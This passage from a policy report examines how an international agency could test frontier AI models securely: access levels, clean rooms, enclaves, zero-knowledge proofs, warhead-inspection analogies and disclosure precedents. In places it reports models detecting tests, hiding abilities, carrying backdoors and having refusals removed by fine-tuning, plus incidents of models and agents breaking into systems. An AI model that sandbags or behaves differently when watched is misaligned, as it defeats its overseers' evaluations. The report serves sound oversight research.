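With p at one in 1,000, an evaluator who asks 100 times will miss the instructions about 90% of the time. Cutting the miss rate to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts, and a patient criminal could make as many. The formula also assumes that the evaluator has found the right wording, and nobody can try every wording. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

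Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived its testers, but this may have been because it had detected the test.

Black-box access reveals little about how a company built its model, but it can still be dangerous. An account for the helpful-only version counts as black-box access, and someone planning a cyberattack would find that account more useful than anything in Alder's training records.

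### Grey-box access

At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). With grey-box access an evaluator can read these figures, usually as logarithms called *log-probabilities*. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a dangerous answer has four words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, then:

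0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

The evaluator gets the one-in-1,000 figure from a single reading instead of thousands of attempts. This works for an answer whose wording the evaluator already knows, such as an ingredient's name, but less well for a page of instructions, which a model could phrase in many ways.

Charnock and colleagues also put *fine-tuning* here, which is further training on examples the evaluator supplies. After fine-tuning on a few hundred cooperative answers, a model that refuses to discuss viruses may do so readily, and a model that was hiding an ability may reveal it. This test is especially important if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, because they could undo its refusals in the same way. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is safe, since the evaluator may have chosen the wrong examples.

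The information leaked is more technical than with black-box access. A model might compute scores for 100,000 possible next words from an internal list of 8,000 numbers. The lists of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, so an evaluator who collects slightly more than 8,000 full lists can work out the length of the internal list, which is a good clue to the model's size. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini did this in 2024 to two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20. Alder would not want a competitor to learn this figure, but nobody could use it to harm the public.

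The by-products of the tests are more hazardous. A set of examples that removes a model's refusals would be useful to anyone with fine-tuning access, and so would a list of questions that get past the filters. The evaluators created both during the tests, so Alder could not have planned in advance how to protect them.

### White-box access

Evaluators with white-box access can also see and change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it handles a question. They can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change to each number would alter the answer. They can use the gradients to search for a harmful answer instead of guessing at wordings, or change the activations directly and see what the model produces. They can also train simple detectors, called probes, to recognize patterns in the activations that accompany lying. A probe might catch a model that deliberately fails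 a test, which is very hard to notice from its answers alone.

The evidence that this works comes almost entirely from models that anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model. The best closed models may be harder to read, and a probe that seems to detect lying may instead be detecting something that often accompanies lying.

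White-box access also carries the greatest risk to the company. With enough activations and gradients, an evaluator may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and perhaps some of the weights. An evaluator who holds a copy of the weights doesn't need to reconstruct anything. But a company can offer white-box tests without handing over a copy. It can let evaluators send instructions through an interface to machines it controls, or invite them to its premises, as Alder did. An evaluator could still steal something, but it would take time and leave traces.

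### Information and time

Documents about a model can save evaluators a lot of guesswork. If Alder tells them which dangerous subjects it removed from the training data, they can check whether the removal worked. If it shares its own test results, they can look for gaps. A company can choose how much to share. For its internal tests, it might confirm only that its results do not contradict the evaluators', as OpenAI once did for METR, an American non-profit that tests models. Or it might describe its methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts. The transcripts are the best evidence, but they may name particular pathogens or describe weaknesses in the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest blacking out hazardous details that the result does not depend on, and sending the most sensitive files only to evaluators with strong security.

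Giving evaluators more time exposes less than giving them documents, but it takes up the company's staff hours and may delay a release. In one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly run tests they already have. They need longer to design new tests or repeat ones that broke. A rushed team can also overstate a danger because it has no time to check a strange result. But the longer an evaluation runs, the more likely it is that the company will change the model in the meantime, as Alder did, and that the version tested will not be the one on sale.

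Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Black-box, with the helpful-only version, earlier versions, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, freer retraining and direct use of the filters |
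| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; brief statements about the company's own tests; how its safeguards work | Adds detailed test methods and the settings for running the model | Adds the make-up of the training data, full test reports with transcripts, and the exact thresholds of the filters |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
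| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a large jump in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

A company can choose a different level in each row. One that worries most about its training recipe could allow deeper access to the model and hold back the documents. This would have suited Alder, because its recipe, unlike its weights, is easy to remember. But access in one row is a poor substitute for access in another. Evaluators with every document and only black-box access would probably still miss a backdoor, and white-box access is of little use to evaluators who have no time to use it.

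Alder's evaluation doesn't fit any one level. The evaluators had 25 working days, which meets the standard for time, but they had access to the weights for only five of them. That may be enough time to run existing probes, but it is probably too little to develop new ones for an unfamiliar model.

### What outside evaluators have been getting

In practice, evaluators have often had less than Access Level 1, mostly because they had too little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, earlier that year, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had allowed more than 20 working days.

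Companies have sometimes given outsiders broader use of their models. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune a model and read log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safeguards, along with filter scores and lists of known weaknesses. This information is among the most useful an attacker could have, and the companies gave it to governments because they wanted help finding vulnerabilities.

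Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer Access Level 2 now without much risk. They point out that companies already submit to outside assessments voluntarily, so the benefits probably outweigh the dangers. This is reasonable evidence about the limited access companies have chosen to give, but weaker evidence about deeper access, which they have mostly withheld.

The access an agency needs also depends on how much its members distrust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, which measure how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks and largely take the company's word. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not deliberate concealment. For example, a company could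 hide a second, more dangerous model by not mentioning it. An audit at this level might cost $300,000 to $600,000.

At the second level, auditors work for months and rely mainly on evidence they collect themselves. The third requires white-box access to all the company's models, and the fourth adds unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share nothing with one another. The fourth level, meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the US and China, is not yet feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more auditing. Still, the levels present an international agency with an awkward choice, because the governments most likely to demand strong assurance are rivals of the company's home state, which would most want to keep the necessary evidence from them.

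### Clean rooms, logs and contracts

Companies in other industries regularly show secrets to outsiders. When two competitors plan to merge, each needs to know the other's prices and customers to judge the deal, but they will still be competitors if it fails. They put the files in a *clean room*, an isolated set of computers, and let only a *clean team* see them. The team's members take no part in setting prices, and they report general conclusions to their own side without revealing the figures.

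Brundage and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for AI. Two of the agency's six evaluators might read Alder's training recipe in a locked room and tell the other four only which abilities to test. Those two would then not evaluate Alder's competitors for a time. This addresses the risk that an evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, which secrecy pledges do little to prevent. It also makes the best evaluators, who are already few, less available.

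A company can limit the damage further through *least privilege*, which applies the need-to-know rule to computer accounts. The biology specialist's account would open only the biology tests and would stop working on the last day. The company can also divide a task so that no one can finish it alone. For instance, an evaluator might have to request permission to copy a file out of the clean room, and an Alder employee might have to approve it. Banks, drug makers and their regulators also use escorts, background checks, reading rooms and bans on connecting personal devices.

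All these measures work immediately, without help from a judge, though logs deter only people who expect somebody to read them and act. A record of who opened which file can still help catch a thief. Alder would also learn the evaluators' questions from its own logs, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that also stop the company from watching the tests. Enclaves and cryptography may eventually allow this.

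Non-disclosure agreements, clauses that make an evaluator pay for a leak, and bans on joining a competitor within a year all depend on a court or an arbitrator. Some places refuse to enforce the bans on joining a competitor. Professional penalties depend less on courts, because a licensing body can strike off an auditor without going to court, but no such body exists yet for AI auditors.

This is the weak part of the list for an international agency. If its staff had the usual immunity, no court would hear Alder's case against them, even if each had signed an agreement with the company. UN bodies often accept arbitration in their commercial contracts for this reason, and an AI agency could do the same in its access agreement with each company. But damages would not undo the leak of a hazardous method, so measures that prevent such leaks would still be needed.

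### The law in the EU, Britain and the United States

The European Union has the most developed rules. Article 78 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, binds the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, expressly including source code, as well as public and national security. Article 78 is therefore broader than the chemical inspectors' tests of harm, and it should cover a dangerous method that nobody owns. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information and issue warnings.

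The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, can use this information in its own tests. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024). It may then require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Act lets it request access through an interface or other technical means, which can include access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the Office has had at most four months to use these powers.

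Companies can also hire evaluators themselves, under a Code of Practice that they may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The relevant chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "providers of the most advanced models". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises its terms. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless they have shown that it is as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give these evaluators adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

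"Adequate" is open to interpretation, and so is "appropriate", the Code's word for how companies should assess and reduce risks. The Code's glossary (European Commission, 2025) defines an appropriate method as one that is suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether it is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these three standards, but this is their own reading, and a company could reasonably read the Code differently. The Code is more precise about time and treats 20 working days as adequate for most tests. By that standard, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of the time they needed.

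The two European routes also protect secrets differently. An expert the AI Office appoints owes secrecy under Article 78, while an evaluator Alder hires probably owes it mainly under a contract with Alder. Alder could write that contract broadly enough to cover embarrassing findings. The Code offers some protection, because signatories promise not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about well-founded concerns over serious risks.

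The Code also suggests how an international agency could delete transcripts and still defend its verdict. Signatories must keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and show them to the AI Office on request. The agency could delete its own copy of the transcripts and rely on Alder's, provided it kept a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

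The national institutes in Britain and the United States have obtained models by voluntary agreement. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the UK institute has tested models before release with the companies' consent. Companies have cooperated in ways that a legal order might not have secured, such as by sharing early versions of their safeguards. But a company that dislikes a result can offer less next time, so an institute may hesitate to publish awkward findings.

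Companies may trust the institutes partly because national law enforces their promise of secrecy. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime and can go to prison for up to a year. The EU's Court of Justice can order the EU to pay for damage its institutions cause. An international agency would offer neither protection unless its founding treaty created it. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may also limit what foreign nationals can see. Alder's home government could therefore let its own institute's staff examine the weights but bar the agency's staff.

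### How much risk does an evaluator add?

Companies can leak confidential information without any evaluator being involved. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through outside software for sales, personnel and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral's draft report lists the material they reached, including salary data, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing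 all its tests. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

The intrusion took place under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, so it was closer to an inspection than to a theft. The European Commission's definition of a non-state outside attacker assumes about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in much less time, though Anthropic presumably protects its model weights far better than business records such as salary lists.

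Earlier the same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device about a week before the arrest and used its own models to trace it. The company said it had evidence of plans to plant more recorders and that this one had advanced encryption. It had no sign that the engineer had wrongly obtained weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, the recorder was meant to capture conversations about technology, which clean rooms and access logs do not protect.

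The closest comparison for an outside evaluator is a leak involving a contractor. Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, by guessing its online location. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they based the guess on Anthropic's naming habits, which they had learned from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. They reportedly used the model only for simple jobs such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Details like naming habits can help intruders reach a model even if no passwords leak. An agency's files would be full of such details, and its staff might not think of them as secrets.

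None of these three cases began with a safety evaluator, but evaluators have caused another kind of trouble. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test connected to the internet, and models then broke into real systems. Anthropic had at least run those tests on machines with no access to its own sensitive systems. No evaluator is known to have leaked anything, which is mildly reassuring, but there have been few evaluators, they have had little access, and a careful theft could have gone unnoticed.

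Comparing person-days of access gives a rough estimate of the added risk. Suppose 300 Alder employees can use the unreleased model for 250 working days a year, or 75,000 person-days. Six evaluators with access for 25 days add 150 person-days, or 0.2%. To double the risk of a leak, an evaluator would have to be 500 times as likely as an employee to leak on any given day. If only 20 employees can use the helpful-only version, the evaluators add 3% to its person-days, which is still a modest increase.

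This calculation counts people but not the material they take away. It is probably about right as long as the evaluators work on Alder's machines and leave everything there, and in that case Alder's security objection to them is weak. It is wrong once the agency stores transcripts, records of defeated safeguards and company filings on its own computers. An agency that tested ten companies would hold the worst findings about all ten in one place, so a thief who now has to break into each company would need to succeed only once.

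## Can a model be tested without revealing the model or the tests?

An agency that stored neither models nor answers would have little for a thief to take, but a test still has to bring the model and the questions together somewhere, and each side has good reason to keep its part secret. Alder won't hand over its weights, because anyone with a copy has the whole product. The agency won't hand over its questions, partly because its marking guide contains correct answers about growing viruses. A question also becomes much less useful once a developer has seen it. Standard sets of questions become less reliable as they leak into training data, as Paskov and colleagues point out, and this can happen by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, warns that a developer could also deliberately train a dangerous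 model on the questions to make it look harmless.

Alder's servers recorded most of the question bank, so the agency would need new questions for Alder 5. Few people can write good questions about viruses.

### Where the test could run

If the test runs at Alder, the agency has to trust Alder not to copy the questions, swap in a weaker model or alter the answers. If it runs at the agency, Alder has to trust the agency's staff, its computer security and, indirectly, every government that might have a spy there. Alder would also need its own government's permission to send the weights abroad.

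The alternative is a site that both sides guard. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how countries such as the US and China could check each other's AI work. They propose *mutually trusted data centres*, which all parties are confident will not leak what runs inside them. They list these centres among the projects that need to start early. Guards from both sides could make sure that nobody was ever alone with the machines. Both sides would still have to trust the equipment and the host country, whose government could send in soldiers. A joint site probably makes more sense for two rival states than for an agency that tests ten companies, because each company would have to move its most valuable property there.

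### An enclave test, step by step

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, the technique combines encrypted memory, restricted input and output, and proof from the hardware of which code is running. In principle, the enclave could be in Alder's building without Alder seeing the questions, or in the agency's without the agency seeing the weights.

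Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built such a test at the University of Cambridge. Adapted to Alder, it would work like this:

1. Alder and the agency agree on a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs a score. Both sides can read it. Alder also publishes a fingerprint of its weights, and the agency publishes one of its questions and marking guide.
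2. The enclave loads the program and creates two keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key opens it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and the public key. This step is called *attestation*. Both sides check the signature against the chip maker's records, and the fingerprint against the program they agreed on.
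4. Alder locks its weights and the agency locks its questions. Both send the locked files to the enclave.
5. The enclave opens the files, computes their fingerprints and stops if either differs from the published one.
6. The program runs the test in a walled-off area, so that nothing hidden in the model or the test files can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
7. The enclave outputs one score, with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the program, the model and the tests. It then shuts down and loses its memory.

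The fingerprints prevent the agency from choosing harder questions afterwards, and prevent Alder from claiming that the agency tested some other model.

Trust in the test result depends on the chip maker's signature. The maker could sign a false statement, or its government could order it to. The main makers of enclave hardware are American, so a Chinese developer would have good reason to refuse to rely on them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each side can choose which signature to trust. But this makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose both the weights and the questions.

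Researchers have broken into enclaves from several leading hardware makers, and although makers usually fix the flaws, they can't recover what has already leaked. Designers have also tended to accept weaker protection against physical attack in return for speed, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). It therefore still matters where the test runs, because the side that hosts the machine has the best chance of getting into it. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Keeping the machine at Alder in a locked cage, with seals and cameras like those the IAEA uses, would be cheaper than building a joint data centre. If someone opened the cage, the agency would at least know that this had happened and that it needed new test questions.

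### How fast the enclaves ran

Schnabl and colleagues tried their design on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. They used Amazon servers whose enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. To fit the model in, they compressed it to four bits per weight. They asked it 500 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks.

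The enclave, running a compressed model, produced 1.84 tokens a second, while a GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's 12 cents. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for the same work on an ordinary processor without an enclave. The compressed model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, at 51.4% compared with 58.9%. A safety test could therefore miss a danger, because the weakened copy may fail at a dangerous task that the real model can do.

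At these speeds, and with 4,096 tokens per attempt, the about 3,000 attempts needed to find a one-in-1,000 answer would take 77 days in the Cambridge enclave and 17 hours on the GPU.

Speed is no longer a strong objection to enclaves, because newer hardware has removed most of this gap. According to the same survey, a GPU enclave slows an eight-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter model by almost nothing, which would bring the 77 days down to about 18 hours. Frontier models are too big for one chip, and the Cambridge group listed the lack of enclaves spanning several GPUs as a limit. But current Nvidia systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

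A stronger objection is that good testers read the model's answers. In Alder's evaluation, a specialist found the dangerous prompt by trying one, reading the answer and trying again. A tester who sees only a single score at the end can't work that way. The enclave is better suited to long automated tests. These could include some that need white-box access, because the agreed program could examine the model's internals and report only its findings.

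### What an output limit protects

The designers of an enclave also have to decide how much may come out of it. Suppose a model has one trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in all, and the machine can send out no more than 10 megabytes a day. Stealing the whole model through that channel would take:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per day = 200,000 days, or about 548 years

A thief who first compressed the weights to four bits each would still need 137 years to get them out. But the same rate limit gives almost no protection to a dangerous finding, because a method for making something harmful may fill only five kilobytes. A thief could get one such method out in 43 seconds, or 2,000 in a day.

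Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. They say the method works less well for a public service, whose servers may send out about a terabyte of text a day. Two days of that traffic could carry the whole model. A test machine with one user is much easier to restrict. Even there, 10 megabytes holds well over a million words, which a competitor could use to train its own model to imitate Alder's.

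To protect findings, the agency would have to restrict what the output can express. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, too little to describe a method. Separate right-or-wrong marks on 500 questions can carry 500 bits, enough to hide a password if someone had added code for that to the marking program. This is one reason both sides should read the program first. But restricting the output also limits what the agency can learn about the model.

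### What zero-knowledge proofs add

Using an enclave requires trusting the chip maker. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by using mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alder would run the model on its own machines and send each answer with a proof that it came from the weights whose fingerprint Alder had published. Anyone could check the proof, even years later, without seeing the weights.

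The proof is useful only if checking it is much cheaper than repeating the work, and an old trick shows how this is possible. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose Alder claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether:

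A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because Alder could not have known r in advance. Modern systems use similar but more elaborate random checks to cover every step of the model's computation. They also mask the numbers, so the checker learns nothing about the weights.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with seven billion parameters. Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) used the much larger DeepSeek-V3 but timed proofs only for selected parts of it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters.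 Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its running times. Solberg published a competing system the same month in *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek (Wang) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion, selected parts only | 57 hours for one matrix multiplication, on a workstation | A third of a second | Yes |
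| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU | 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 19 seconds | No |

FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load, according to Pogorelec. That is far too much for every reply a company sends, but an evaluation needs far fewer replies. With Sable, proving 3,000 attempts of 4,096 tokens each would keep one GPU busy for just over three days and cost about $190. But Sable leaves out the masking, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Alder could therefore answer only six questions of 3,000 attempts each before its weights were exposed. Solberg recommends the system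 for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about the reply. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof covers one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check the random selection among likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one the company runs. Companies run their models in rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the order of the calculations. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so the prover converts the model first. The converted model's most likely next token differs from the original's at about 7% to 9% of positions with FlashProve, and nearly 14% with Sable's 32-billion-parameter model. This may not matter much for a question about dangerous knowledge,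 since two of Sable's converted models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests. But Alder could fairly object to a verdict on a model it doesn't sell, unless it agreed to sell the converted one.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving random samples of the calculations that the company's servers actually ran. At the default setting, however, a company could skip just under half the computation and still pass. Lowering that to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. For an agency, the largest problem with these systems is that Alder has to read the questions to answer them, so the proofs protect the model but not the tests. Other methods let a computer work on encrypted questions, but they add a lot of computing, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes. An enclave is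 therefore still the practical choice for secret tests.

### How inspectors could check a warhead

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a real warhead, but the owner can't let them measure it freely because a warhead's radiation reveals its design.

One solution is an *information barrier*. A detector measures the object inside a closed box, a simple computer compares the result with agreed limits, and the inspectors see only a red or green light. From 1996 to 2002, the US, Russia and the IAEA developed such equipment for plutonium from weapons. It was meant to check that the object contained plutonium, that the mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and that the amount exceeded an agreed minimum. American laboratories demonstrated a version to Russian visitors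 in 2000, but the three parties never put the system into use.

The hardest part was getting both sides to trust the box. The owner worried that it might record too much, and the inspectors worried that someone had rigged it to show green. Each side wanted to be the last to examine it in private. Experts proposed building several identical boxes and letting the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. An AI agency could do the same with enclave machines, although a modern GPU is much harder to examine than a detector with a few simple circuits.

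In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method for showing that a warhead is identical to a reference warhead without measuring its secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons through each object at a set of detectors, which the owner has loaded in advance with hidden counts. If 300 neutrons would pass through the real design at some point, the owner loads that detector with 700, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000. Every other detector also ends at 1,000, whatever the design, so the inspectors see a uniform image that reveals nothing secret. A fake that lets through 450 neutrons instead of 300 brings the first detector to 1,150.

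A dishonest owner could load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors goes with which object, so the trick fails half the time. After five repeats, the owner has about a 3% chance of going undetected. Researchers at Princeton showed in 2016 that the idea works, using blocks of metal instead of warheads.

This method's comparison is easy to make for AI, because a fingerprint already shows whether two sets of weights are identical. The harder task, and the main one for an AI agency, is to find out whether a model is dangerous. Warhead inspectors don't have to find that out about a warhead. The US, Russia and the IAEA also agreed in advance on what a green light would mean, but there is no agreed measurement that shows whether a model can help a novice grow a virus.

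### An AI as the inspector

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could carry out the evaluation. The two sides might build it together, seal it in an enclave with the model under test and allow only its verdict to leave. Unlike a fixed list of questions, it could follow up on odd answers, as the specialist did with Alder 4. It could also read dangerous instructions without any person seeing them. Afterwards, the operators could erase it along with everything it had learned.

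An AI inspector is attractive because it would combine the judgement of a human tester with the secrecy of an information barrier. But rigging would be harder to rule out than in a detector, which engineers can take apart. Nobody can read a trillion weights and rule out a hidden instruction to pass models from one country. Building the inspector jointly helps less than it seems to, since either side could secretly add something to the training data.

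The AI inspector would also have to be about as capable as the models it examines, or it might be fooled. The few companies that can build such a system are the ones under inspection. An AI that is very good at getting virus instructions out of other models would itself be dangerous, so the agency would have to guard its weights too. If the inspector failed Alder 4, Alder would want to know why, and nobody could explain the result without opening the records.

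The two sides could at least measure how good the inspector is. Each would secretly prepare some models with a hidden dangerous ability and some without, and see how often the inspector told them apart. A good score would justify using the inspector alongside human testers to search for weaknesses on a large scale, but would not rule out a hidden instruction that takes effect only on the day of a real inspection. Scher and Thiergart say the approach depends on favourable developments in AI. Rival states would need it most, but for now it is more realistic between a company and an agency that broadly trust each other.

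### What the mathematics cannot settle

Even a perfect enclave test of Alder 4 can't show that customers get the same weights the agency tested. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators currently have no way to confirm this, and zero-knowledge proofs would probably help an agency most here. Suppose Alder secretly answers 1% of requests with another model. If the agency demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one substituted reply. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving 300 replies of 1,024 tokens would take one GPU about 47 minutes, although the setting that checks every token might be slower. Alder would also have to run the converted model for its customers, or honest replies would sometimes fail the check.

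Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check whether companies keep to limits on the pace of AI development. But the proofs cover only the replies that someone asks about, and the agency would have no replies to check from a more dangerous model that Alder used solely for its own research. Finding that model would take inspections and informants. Even a tiny update to Alder's model would also change its fingerprint, so it would no longer match the tested one, and the agency would need a rule for which updates require a new test.

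No proof can show that a model answered as well as it could. A proof can establish that Alder 4 gave a useless answer, but not whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for Alder to train the model to fail them, but a model could still recognise a test by its style. Fine-tuning and probes could also run inside the enclave, but neither is reliable enough to establish whether a model is withholding knowledge.

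The result would persuade people who helped design the box and agreed on what it measures, but others may doubt it. Without a transcript to support it, a failing score would probably not persuade Alder's government to block a product worth billions, and a passing score would not reassure a country that distrusts Alder.

The agency could make a bare verdict more convincing without releasing anything dangerous. It could run an older, public model through the same enclave to give people a familiar score for comparison. It could also publish its harmless questions after retiring them, provided that before the test it had given them a separate fingerprint that outsiders could check. The enclave could lock the full transcript with a key split between Alder, the agency and a neutral panel, so that all three would have to agree to open it in a dispute. But somebody would then have to guard the transcript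 for as long as the method it described remained dangerous.

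## Who should be told of a dangerous finding, and in how much detail?

An agency can keep a transcript secret for decades, but it has to share the result with those who can repair Alder 4 and those who can stop its sale until it is repaired. International bodies have already had to decide who could read about weapons and badly guarded airports, choosing between treating member states equally and telling only those who needed to know.

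### Iraq's declaration of 2002

In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes. On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, some of which described its past weapons work in technical detail that could have helped another country repeat it.

On the Friday, the Security Council had decided that UN experts would screen Iraq's arms declaration before any member saw it. It reversed that decision on Sunday night. Colombia, which held the Council's presidency, announced that members with "the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation" would get the whole document, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002). In practice these were the five permanent members. The United States took the Council's only copy to Washington to make duplicates for Britain, France, Russia and China, according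 to an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily. Colombia had to wait for an edited version because it was an elected member.

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, had "no problem" with the decision, but Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that it contradicted "every kind of logic the Security Council used to work on".

Hans Blix's inspectors then edited the chemical and biological parts, and the IAEA edited the nuclear part (UN News, *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members*, 2002). On 17 December the ten elected members received about 3,500 pages. Syria returned its copy the next day and said it would not be a party to the Council's conclusions (Dawn, *Syria protests edited copy of Iraq document*). Syria's ambassador, Wehbe, attended the Council's meeting on 19 December but took no part, because he couldn't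 evaluate a text he hadn't read. The American ambassador called the declaration's omissions a "material breach" of Iraq's obligations (UN News, *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*, 2002). Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, said the whole Council should judge the text, relying on the inspectors.

The split made technical sense for the nuclear pages, because the five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and would learn little from Iraq's attempts. The editors also cut the names of the foreign companies that had supplied Iraq, which made less sense. The Berlin newspaper Die Tageszeitung printed many of the names that same month.

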